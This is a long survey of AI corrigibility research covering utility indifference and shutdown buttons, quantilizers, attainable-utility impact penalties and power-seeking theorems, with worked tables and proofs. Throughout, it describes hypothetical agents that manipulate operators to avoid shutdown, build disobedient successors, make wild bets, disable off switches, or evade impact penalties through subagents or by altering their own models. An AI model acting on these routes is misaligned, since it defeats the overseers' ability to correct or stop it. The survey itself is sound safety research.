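An agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless they succeed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. It also has a reason to change people who would shut it down after something it considers good news. It therefore violates the requirements against causing and preventing a button press, even though it never gives anything up merely to change the probability of one.

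Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that some oddity of this kind is unavoidable. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to some event:

- Weak indifference: if action A is better than action B when the event happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers A.
- Sane pure bets: if A and B make the event equally likely, and A has the higher expected utility, the agent prefers A.

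Audere's example is a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can profit by sending a courier to either country with a bet on the result. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also a persuasive pacifist who will probably talk that country's king into surrendering.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
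|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting favors a bet on Southland over one on Northland. Sending the same bet to Southland saves the fee and pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference favors doing so. But Southland will probably lose if the courier goes there, so sane betting favors switching the bet to Northland. Weak indifference then favors sending that bet to Northland to save the fee, which completes a cycle of preferences. Audere shows how to build a similar case for any utility function that does not treat all outcomes alike.

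The 2015 agent satisfies weak indifference, so it cannot also satisfy sane betting. If its normal goal is to make paperclips, it will accept a bet that creates one paperclip when nobody presses the button and destroys a million when somebody does, even if a press is almost certain.

One commenter on Audere's post answered that we should not want the sane-bets condition. Suppose an AI whose job is to raise human intelligence can either run careful studies or release a virus that works faster and makes people never want to shut the AI down. Both plans carry almost no risk of shutdown, so the condition favors the virus. It treats people who are content with the AI the same as people whose values the AI has rewritten. Audere does not claim that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, and recommends looking for agents that violate one or both conditions in limited, harmless ways.

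### The shutdown routine and the person at the button

The compensating term makes the agent follow U_S after a press, whatever U_S rewards. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can write U_S correctly, but they call this unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machines at once. If it had to take down everything it had started, parts of the agent would have to stay active for hours or days.

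Indifference also does nothing to ensure that people press the button when they should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the human in their model and call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it has three properties:

- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the human requests it, along with any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: it ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, shutting down would be better than continuing.
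- Caution: shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than neutral on average. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable.

They prove that an agent with all three properties does the human no harm on average. They also prove that utility indifference can produce a weaker version, in which the agent obeys the shutdown requests that actually arise but might not obey one in a situation it never expected to face.

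Even the weaker result needs four assumptions. There must always be some chance that the human will request shutdown and some chance that they won't, and shutting down must never harm the human on average. The other two assumptions concern the plans that best serve the agent's normal goal when nobody requests shutdown. Every such plan must leave the human vigilant, and must leave the agent and its creations able to shut down. The result depends heavily on these last two assumptions, which rule out manipulation and disobedient successors in advance.

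Carey and Everitt also give a counterexample in which the vigilance assumption fails. Manipulating the operator raises the agent's normal reward and sometimes stops the operator from requesting a shutdown that the operator would have wanted. The indifferent agent manipulates the operator to get the reward, and the missing request is a side effect. The agent then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The human's average utility is −1/4, where 0 is neutral.

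### Attempts to close the gaps

Causal indifference is a variant designed to make the agent prepare for shutdown. For each plan, the agent imagines one world in which an outside intervention presses the button and another in which an intervention keeps it unpressed. The plan's score is U_S in the pressed world plus U_N in the unpressed one. In the construction example, including the shutdown code scores 2 + 9.9 = 11.9 and leaving it out scores −1,000 + 10 = −990, so the agent includes it. Building the arm that presses the button on tails no longer helps, because the arm doesn't make heads more likely in the imagined unpressed world.

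Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a fully instructable agent if obedience is possible and the best-scoring plans are cautious and leave the human vigilant. These conditions are much less demanding about successors than those for utility indifference. But the agent still manipulates the operator in their counterexample, and it still accepts the paperclip bet if U_S doesn't count paperclips. In *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, Taylor (2016) adds that ignoring most of the real probabilities gives the agent strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions and behavior.

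*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for agents of any ability level and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, but powerful enough attackers could still break it. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that Holtman's method runs into difficulty when the model includes the agent itself or its shutdown signals.

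*Corrigibility Transformation* offers its own construction, which it says meets every requirement on the 2015 list except the one about successors. It also offers an extension to cover that one. The designers first give the agent a free option to refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown. Preventing a request would then waste effort, because the agent could simply refuse it. Next, the designers score each action by what it would achieve for the original goal if the agent refused, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only the score of its current action, so it has no reason to protect future scores.

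Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10, a detour to disable the shutdown signals lowers this to 9, and the bonus is 0.1. Going straight and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, more than any alternative. The construction requires every way of blocking requests to lower the agent's score at least slightly. Because the score treats the agent as if it had refused, the agent has no reason to accept a lower score to repair a broken channel for requests. The 2015 paper includes such repair in its general description of corrigibility, but not among the five requirements.

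Some simple learning algorithms have a limited form of indifference. According to Arbital, a Q-learning agent estimates the value of a situation from the best next step available, so interruptions don't teach it that the situation is bad. An agent using SARSA, a related algorithm, learns from what actually happens next and may come to avoid places where people interrupt it. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to SARSA fixes this. Their result covers agents that cannot modify themselves, so it doesn't show whether an agent would keep its shutdown mechanism. Other researchers train agents to be neutral about how long they run.

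### Is a partial guarantee enough?

The 2015 construction proves that an agent can maximize expected utility and shut down on command, yet be unwilling to give up anything to change the probability of the command. This refutes the claim that every such agent will give up something to stay on. It is consistent with Thornley's theorem because the compensation removes the difference in expected utility that makes the theorem's agents interfere. If U_S is correct, the agent fully meets the requirement to shut down on command. But it fails the requirement about successors, and its strange bets violate the requirements against preventing and causing a button press. The construction is therefore an existence proof for one part of corrigibility.

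One reply is that a safeguard can be useful without meeting the whole list. Thorstad's narrower standard covers only shutdown requests that would avert an existential catastrophe. The agent must comply with these requests and not try to prevent them, but the standard doesn't require honesty, repair or the preservation of safety measures. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. An indifferent agent comes much closer to meeting this standard, but still falls short if it has a motive to change people who would shut it down after good news.

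Proponents can also combine indifference with other safeguards, as Armstrong did from the start in his detonator scenario. Armstrong and O'Rourke say their methods can be used "individually or in combination". Carey and Everitt suggest using indifference to discourage lying, examining a system's internal workings to detect lying, and penalizing large side effects to promote caution.

Other safeguards can fill some gaps better than others. Engineers can test and repair the button themselves, so it may not matter much that the agent won't. Disobedient successors are harder to deal with, because somebody has to check everything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since it may find a way around restrictions its creators thought were solid. That objection has little force against an agent that merely neglects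 its button, but much more against one that gains by manipulating its operators, because that agent has a reason to defeat the other safeguards too.

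## How much harm can a mild or low-impact agent do?

Agents that defer to people and agents that are indifferent to shutdown still take whichever action scores highest. If the score is wrong, as it was for Carey's agent with the sign error, they maximize the wrong thing. Two other proposals weaken the maximizing. A quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring actions in a trusted distribution, and its average harm has a provable upper limit. An agent with an impact penalty loses reward for changing the world, or its own abilities, more than a baseline would.

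### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper. They are meant for agents whose objective is a proxy that only approximates what the designers want. In its announcement *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

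A quantilizer has a setting q, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. It works as follows:

1. The designers supply a base distribution B, which gives every action a a probability B(a). It might describe how often a competent person would take each action in the same situation.
2. The agent ranks the actions by their expected utility according to the proxy.
3. It goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part that fits counts.
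4. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the best-scoring action the base distribution can produce.

Suppose the delivery company described earlier wants an agent to plan its routes. The proxy is driving hours saved, and the base distribution is what the company's human dispatcher usually does. The hidden cost is harm the proxy leaves out.

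| Plan | Dispatcher's probability | Proxy score | Hidden cost | Probability for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's routes | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap two drivers | 30% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regroup the stops by district | 9% | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| Cancel the drivers' breaks | 1% | 8 | 10 | 10% |
| Hack the city's traffic lights | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |

A maximizer would hack the traffic lights. The quantilizer never does, because the dispatcher never does. Other settings of q give these averages:

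| Rule | Proxy score | Hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher (q = 1) | 1.13 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| q = 0.5 | 2.26 | 0.2 | 2.06 |
| q = 0.1 | 5.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| q = 0.01 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Maximizer | 50 | 1,000 | −950 |

### The bound and its proof

Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The procedure never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so P(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

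Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore does, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as the dispatcher, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. In the delivery example, both quantilizers reach these limits because all the harm comes from the dispatcher's highest-scoring plan.

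The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the bound holds however badly the designers specified it, even if a bug has reversed every sign. The designers also don't have to know the cost function, which can cover anything harmful, including interference with an off switch. If every action that disables the switch has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability that the agent disables the switch. If a human operator would disable it once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 1,000. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about human wishes or have a compensating term.

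Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of any rule that satisfies the same bound for all nonnegative cost functions.

To see why, suppose a rule takes some action a with probability greater than B(a)/q. If a cost function puts all the harm on that action, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times that of the base distribution. A rule that is safe against every cost function must therefore give each action a probability of at most B(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest average score within these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

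So no other rule scores higher on the proxy while protecting equally well against harms the designers know nothing about. Designers who know something about the harms can improve on this rule. If the company knew that canceling breaks was harmful, it could shift that 10% to swapping drivers. The proxy score would fall from 5.3 to 4.7, but the hidden cost would fall to 0, so the company would gain 4.7 instead of 4.3.

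In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) uses the theorem to argue against a common compromise, in which the agent maximizes a weighted sum of its proxy score and its resemblance to human demonstrations. Such an agent can settle on a single action. If people choose among a thousand equally common actions and the agent always takes one of them, it multiplies the harm from that action by a thousand. This factor grows without limit as the number of possible actions increases.

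### Ten thousand choices

Suppose one action in a million from the base distribution is disastrous, and q is 0.01. The risk per choice is then at most one in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent choices, the expected number of disasters is at most one, compared with 0.01 for the base distribution. The chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63%, compared with about 1%.

The risk gets that high only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disasters were no more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere, the quantilizer would be as safe as the base distribution. But designers use quantilizers because they suspect that some harmful shortcuts score well.

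The risk of a harm that takes several choices can grow much faster. Imagine two bank transfers that are harmless separately but together empty a company's account. If each transfer happens one time in 1,000 under the base distribution, both happen one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might make each transfer one time in 10, and both one time in 100. That raises the risk by a factor of 10,000, and for a harm that takes three such steps the factor could be a million. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games among the problems Taylor identified.

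Designers can bring the factor back to 100 by having the agent rank whole sequences of choices and pick from the top 1% of sequences, but this gives up nearly all of the benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of single choices average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1% of sequences of 10,000 choices average only about 0.027 standard deviations above the mean per choice, because good and bad choices largely average out over a long sequence. Ranking sequences also does not help with the original example, where the bound still allows one expected disaster.

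### How safe is the base distribution?

Developers need to estimate the base distribution's disaster rate to use the bound. To be 95% confident that this rate is below one in a million, they would have to watch about three million actions from the distribution without seeing a disaster, and recognize one if it happened. If they use a model of human behavior instead of actual people, the model's errors about very rare actions matter most, because a quantilizer may make those actions 100 times as common.

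A base distribution can also be acceptable only because its harms and benefits cancel out. Leaving aside the costs in the table, suppose that regrouping the stops has a hidden cost of 60, because it upsets some large customers, and that repeating yesterday's routes has a hidden benefit of 9, because people know when to expect their parcels. On average, the dispatcher loses 0.09 × 60 = 5.4 from regrouping and gains 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 from repeating, so the company notices nothing wrong. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average from regrouping. This is 10 times the dispatcher's loss, so the bound still holds, but the quantilizer never repeats yesterday's routes and so gets none of the benefit that offset the harm. Taylor's paper recognizes this weakness, which according to MIRI arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

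Carey works out which strategy is best in each case. If the hidden part of the true objective can only be harmful, and the demonstrators' hidden harm averages k, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the original delivery example, the average proxy score is 5.3 and k and q are both 0.1, so a company that knows this much, but not which plans are harmful, can guarantee 5.3 − 0.1/0.1 = 4.3. If hidden benefits can be unlimited but hidden harms cannot, either maximizing or imitation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

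The base distribution also determines whether a quantilizer will build something worse than itself. An agent that settles for good-enough results might create a maximizer, since a maximizer is an effective way to get them. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes delegating to a maximizer very unlikely. This condition is plausible for a distribution based on dispatchers, but less so for one based on engineers who write optimization software. A uniform distribution, which makes every possible action equally likely, offers no such protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules its results cover.

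### How much usefulness remains?

Lowering q brings diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of actions score an average of 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 above and the top 0.1% average 3.37 above. Meanwhile, the permitted harm rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times that of the base distribution.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to find anything that its demonstrators would almost never try. If a research team had one chance in a billion of thinking of the experiment that leads to a cure, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably, and the bound would then allow a billion times the usual harm. An engineer can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 actions from a model of human behavior and picking at random from the best ten. This is like employing a person who is usually lucky, and for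 many jobs that would be enough. (Developers of language models often use a different restraint, a training penalty for straying from a base model.)

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In the first, a car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer does not want.

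Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in every task. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed plain imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that meets the conditions of the theorem.

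The theorem is about exact quantilizers, so this does not contradict it. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, and they only approximated the top fraction of human play. But anyone who builds a quantilizer this way will also get an approximation, which the theorem does not cover.

### Charging the agent for its impact

An impact penalty needs a definition of impact, though not a record of trusted behavior. Counting physical changes would not work. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would count as a trivial change by comparison, because it would displace far less mass.

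Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure how much an action changes what the agent is able to achieve. Their method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. A robot that spills paint makes it harder to achieve any goal that involves a clean floor, and one that breaks a machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could make. The designers' true goal is probably among the goals that suffer, even if nobody has written it down. So the designers choose some auxiliary goals, which need not include the true one, and penalize the agent for changing its ability to achieve them:

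R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the severity of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing the agent could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it will stay stuck, lowers the first to 4. The change is 6 out of a total of 16, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25. If the push also raised the second to 8, the penalty would rise to about 0.34, because increases count as well as decreases.

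Penalizing increases discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down. If it hides, it will be able to achieve more than if it does nothing. A penalty for decreases alone would not discourage it from hiding.

The designers must also choose a baseline to compare each action with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away to match the baseline. Turner and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

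### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. In each one, the reward leaves out a side effect that the designers would dislike:

- Crate: the shortest path pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- Person: the shortest path runs into somebody walking back and forth.
- Switch: the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off switch.
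- Vase: after rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, the agent might put it back.
- Pallet: the agent might stop a pallet on its way to a person who is waiting for it.

The experiments used randomly drawn auxiliary goals and compared attainable utility preservation (AUP) with several variants and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent only for making states harder to reach.

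| Agent | Crate | Person | Switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Planning, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Planning, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Planning, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
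| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The default was 30 random goals, but five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together.

The agent without planning fails the switch test because the harm comes later than the action. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can get 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step and get 249. The change used to calculate the penalty is therefore only 1, although the real alternative is being shut down and getting nothing. The planning agent avoids this mistake by using a perfect model of its world to look several steps ahead.

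Raising λ above 1 also makes the agent without planning leave the switch alone. But reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any of the auxiliary goals, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. As a result, the agent never finishes in the worlds where the task is to reach a goal square.

### A larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Colored cells live, die and spread on a large grid. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the experimenters separately measure how much it disturbs fragile green cells. A small neural network, trained on random exploration of the game, supplied a single auxiliary goal. The results below compare AUP with an agent trained the same way but without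 a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

These figures suggest that reducing side effects does not always mean worse performance. It is less clear why the method works. Agents trained with a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but they also earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because additional goals had helped in the gridworlds. They also tested the agents in the same environments used for training.

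The paper proves a relevant bound for an agent that can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way. For any goal that gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the maximum discounted reward the agent can get from the two states differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With SafeLife's discount rate of 0.97 and k = 2, that is 1.97 out of a possible 33.3. An agent can therefore move a crate with little penalty if it can put the crate back. This limits AUP's penalty for reversible actions, but not the harm an AUP agent can do. The main theorem in *Conservative Agency* shows only that a standard learning algorithm settles on stable values when it uses the AUP reward.

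### Objections to impact penalties

Doing nothing is not always safe. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car entering a curve, where doing nothing means a crash. Turner discussed a further problem with the stepwise baseline on the podcast AXRP. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless somebody closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing means a broken vase. The agent would incur a penalty for closing the door, because preserving the vase changes what the agent can achieve, so it has a reason to leave the door open. Turner could think of practical remedies but no clean general solution.

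An agent may also find ways around the measure. AUP tracks the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's finding that an agent penalized for gaining abilities can build a second agent, outside its control, that gains them instead. The first agent could also persuade a person to act for it. And since it judges impact by its own model of the world, it has an incentive to alter that model until its actions appear harmless.

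Choosing λ is also difficult. Designers could start with a very high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Naiff and Goel point out that this works only if there is a stable range of values at which the agent is useful but not harmful, and if people can tell when λ has left that range. An agent may foresee long-term effects that its overseers do not. Turner expects commercial pressure to make this worse, because each of many competing firms could raise its agents' permitted impact a little further.

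Turner has become more doubtful about using AUP on very capable systems. In the interview, Turner said that some versions would help with shutdown but that a sufficiently capable AUP agent should not be called corrigible, partly because the method does little to prevent manipulation. Turner (2022) acknowledges that *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the AUP work, does not present "an approach which reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power". Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method offers no formal guarantee about how often violations occur. They provide one for a related method that becomes stricter after each observed violation. This approach suits harms that people can notice and survive.

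### A cap compared with a price

A quantilizer caps the probability of each action, while an impact penalty lowers the action's reward. With λ = 0.67, an AUP agent that destroys its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal receives a penalty of 0.67. Carey's sign error made a catastrophic action appear to earn a reward of 54, and a reward of that size easily outweighs the penalty. The error would not change a quantilizer's cap, which does not depend on the proxy's values. If the base distribution gives the catastrophic action a probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most 1% of the time.

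Both methods depend on a safe default, but of different kinds. A quantilizer based on records of good human driving would stay on the road in the curve where doing nothing causes a crash, but such records exist only for jobs that trusted people already do. AUP can work on a task that nobody has demonstrated if doing nothing is safe and the auxiliary goals capture the harms that matter.

The evidence for quantilizers and AUP differs too. Taylor's theorem bounds a quantilizer's expected cost under unusually weak assumptions. It holds for every nonnegative cost function and requires neither a rational human nor an optimal policy. A critic who dismisses safety results as products of toy models would have to object to the base distribution or doubt that a trained system samples from it as the theorem requires. AUP has no comparable theorem. The case for it rests on experiments in which one planning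 agent passed five tests, learning agents reduced side effects in a larger game, and small changes to the design made the planning agent fail.

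## What do the theorems predicting power-seeking prove?

Most power-seeking theorems show that, in certain kinds of environments, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes lead an agent to avoid shutdown or keep its options open. Turner and colleagues published the first such theorem in 2021. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it in 2022 to agents that don't optimize, and Krakovna and Kramár extended it in 2023 to goals that fit an agent's training. These theorems don't rule out any particular agent shutting down on request, whereas the bound on a quantilizer's harm holds for every quantilizer.

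### Six ways to assign three rewards

Suppose a warehouse robot will settle permanently into one of three states: off, sorting parcels or patrolling the aisles. The rewards for these states are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the robot enters the state with the highest reward.

| Off | Sorting | Patrolling | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Sorting |
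| 0 | 10 | 5 | Sorting |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Patrolling |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Patrolling |

Being off is best in two of the six rows, and the same is true for any three different rewards. In any row where being off has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the one for sorting makes sorting best, and swapping it with the one for patrolling makes patrolling best. These swaps never produce the same row twice, so for every row in which being off is best, there are at least two in which staying on is best. With n alternatives to shutdown there are n such swaps, and shutdown is best in 1/(n + 1) of the arrangements. That is one in three with two alternatives and one in 101 with a hundred.

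Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They define "most" by comparing the members of each orbit, without assuming anything about which reward functions are likely. The theorem therefore holds even if we know exactly which reward function the robot has, but then it doesn't help us predict what the robot will do. If the designers chose the first row, for example, the robot shuts down, even though four of the six rows favor staying on.

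### Why shutdown counts as losing options

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state s by averaging over reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

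Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that is off stays off, so it gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states picks the better one, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues' main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so only the states where they end up matter. For any single state in which such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else. Because the agent cannot pass through shutdown on its way to another state, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, for example, moving toward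 a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving away keeps thousands of long-run outcomes within reach.

The result depends on the agent's patience. If the discount rate γ is 0, only the next state counts, and having many options later makes no difference. Turner and colleagues also prove a version that holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options left after one action to include an exact copy, under relabeling, of the options left after the other. Few environments meet this condition.

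Seeking power is not always optimal, even in these models. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. But with random rewards, the second route is best two times out of three, because reaching the more powerful state takes a detour. So whether optimal policies tend to seek power depends on the environment, and the claim that they do is not true by definition.

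Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, which the theorems do not prove. They state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Agents that do not optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its parameters, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that whenever the procedure favors set A, n rearrangements of the parameter would make it favor set B instead, and that these rearrangements never produce the same setting twice. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many parameter settings favor B as favor A. The proof generalizes the swapping argument above.

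The warehouse robot therefore doesn't need to choose well. If it always chose the state with the lowest reward, it would still be off in only two of the six rows. If it chose a final state at random, it would be off a third of the time whatever the rewards. (This is different from acting at random, because the robot would still take the actions that lead to the state it chose.) The paper proves that any procedure is retargetable if its choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes and one set of outcomes is suitably larger than the other.

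A procedure that always takes the same action is not retargetable. A quantilizer is also not retargetable if its base distribution gives no probability to disabling its off switch, because no rearrangement of the scores would make it disable the switch.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards for items elsewhere could not affect its behavior. A different algorithm might also be able to explore three more rooms and earn a reward for the items it holds at the end. If it stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword it could find elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword.

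They infer that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable. They then speculate that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals. If so, most reward settings would eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. Applying the theorem to trained systems depends on this speculation. Even if the speculation is correct, the theorem counts possible reward settings, which developers do not choose at random.

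### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) restricts the count to goals that fit an agent's training. It calls a reward function training-compatible if everything the agent learned to do in training is optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level in training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

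Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards always produces another goal compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramár consider an agent that reaches a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to other new states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than the reward of every state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any such state makes it optimal to continue. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90% when n is nine.

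A state counts toward n if the agent's expected number of visits to it, after discounting, is greater than 1. If the agent can stay in a state once it gets there, the state counts when the agent can reach it within 22 steps at a discount rate of 0.9, or within 459 steps at 0.99. The guaranteed share of shutdown-avoiding goals therefore rises with the agent's patience.

The proof relies on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramár acknowledge as simplifications. Rewards are never negative, because an agent that lost something at every step would have a reason to shut down. The agent learns a goal, which training selects at random from the compatible set. The agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it met in training. In their setup, shutdown is also new to the agent. If developers had included the shutdown state in training, swapping its reward might produce a goal that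 no longer fits the training, and the proof would not work as it stands.

| Theorem | What it counts | Assumption about the agent | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rearrangements of a reward function | It follows an optimal policy | Finite, fully observable environment; shutdown is a terminal state |
| 2022 | Rearrangements of any suitable parameter | It is retargetable | Enough distinct rearrangements favor the larger set of outcomes |
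| 2023 | Goals compatible with training | It optimizes a goal that training selects at random | High discount rate; shutdown and everything reachable from the new situation are unfamiliar |

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

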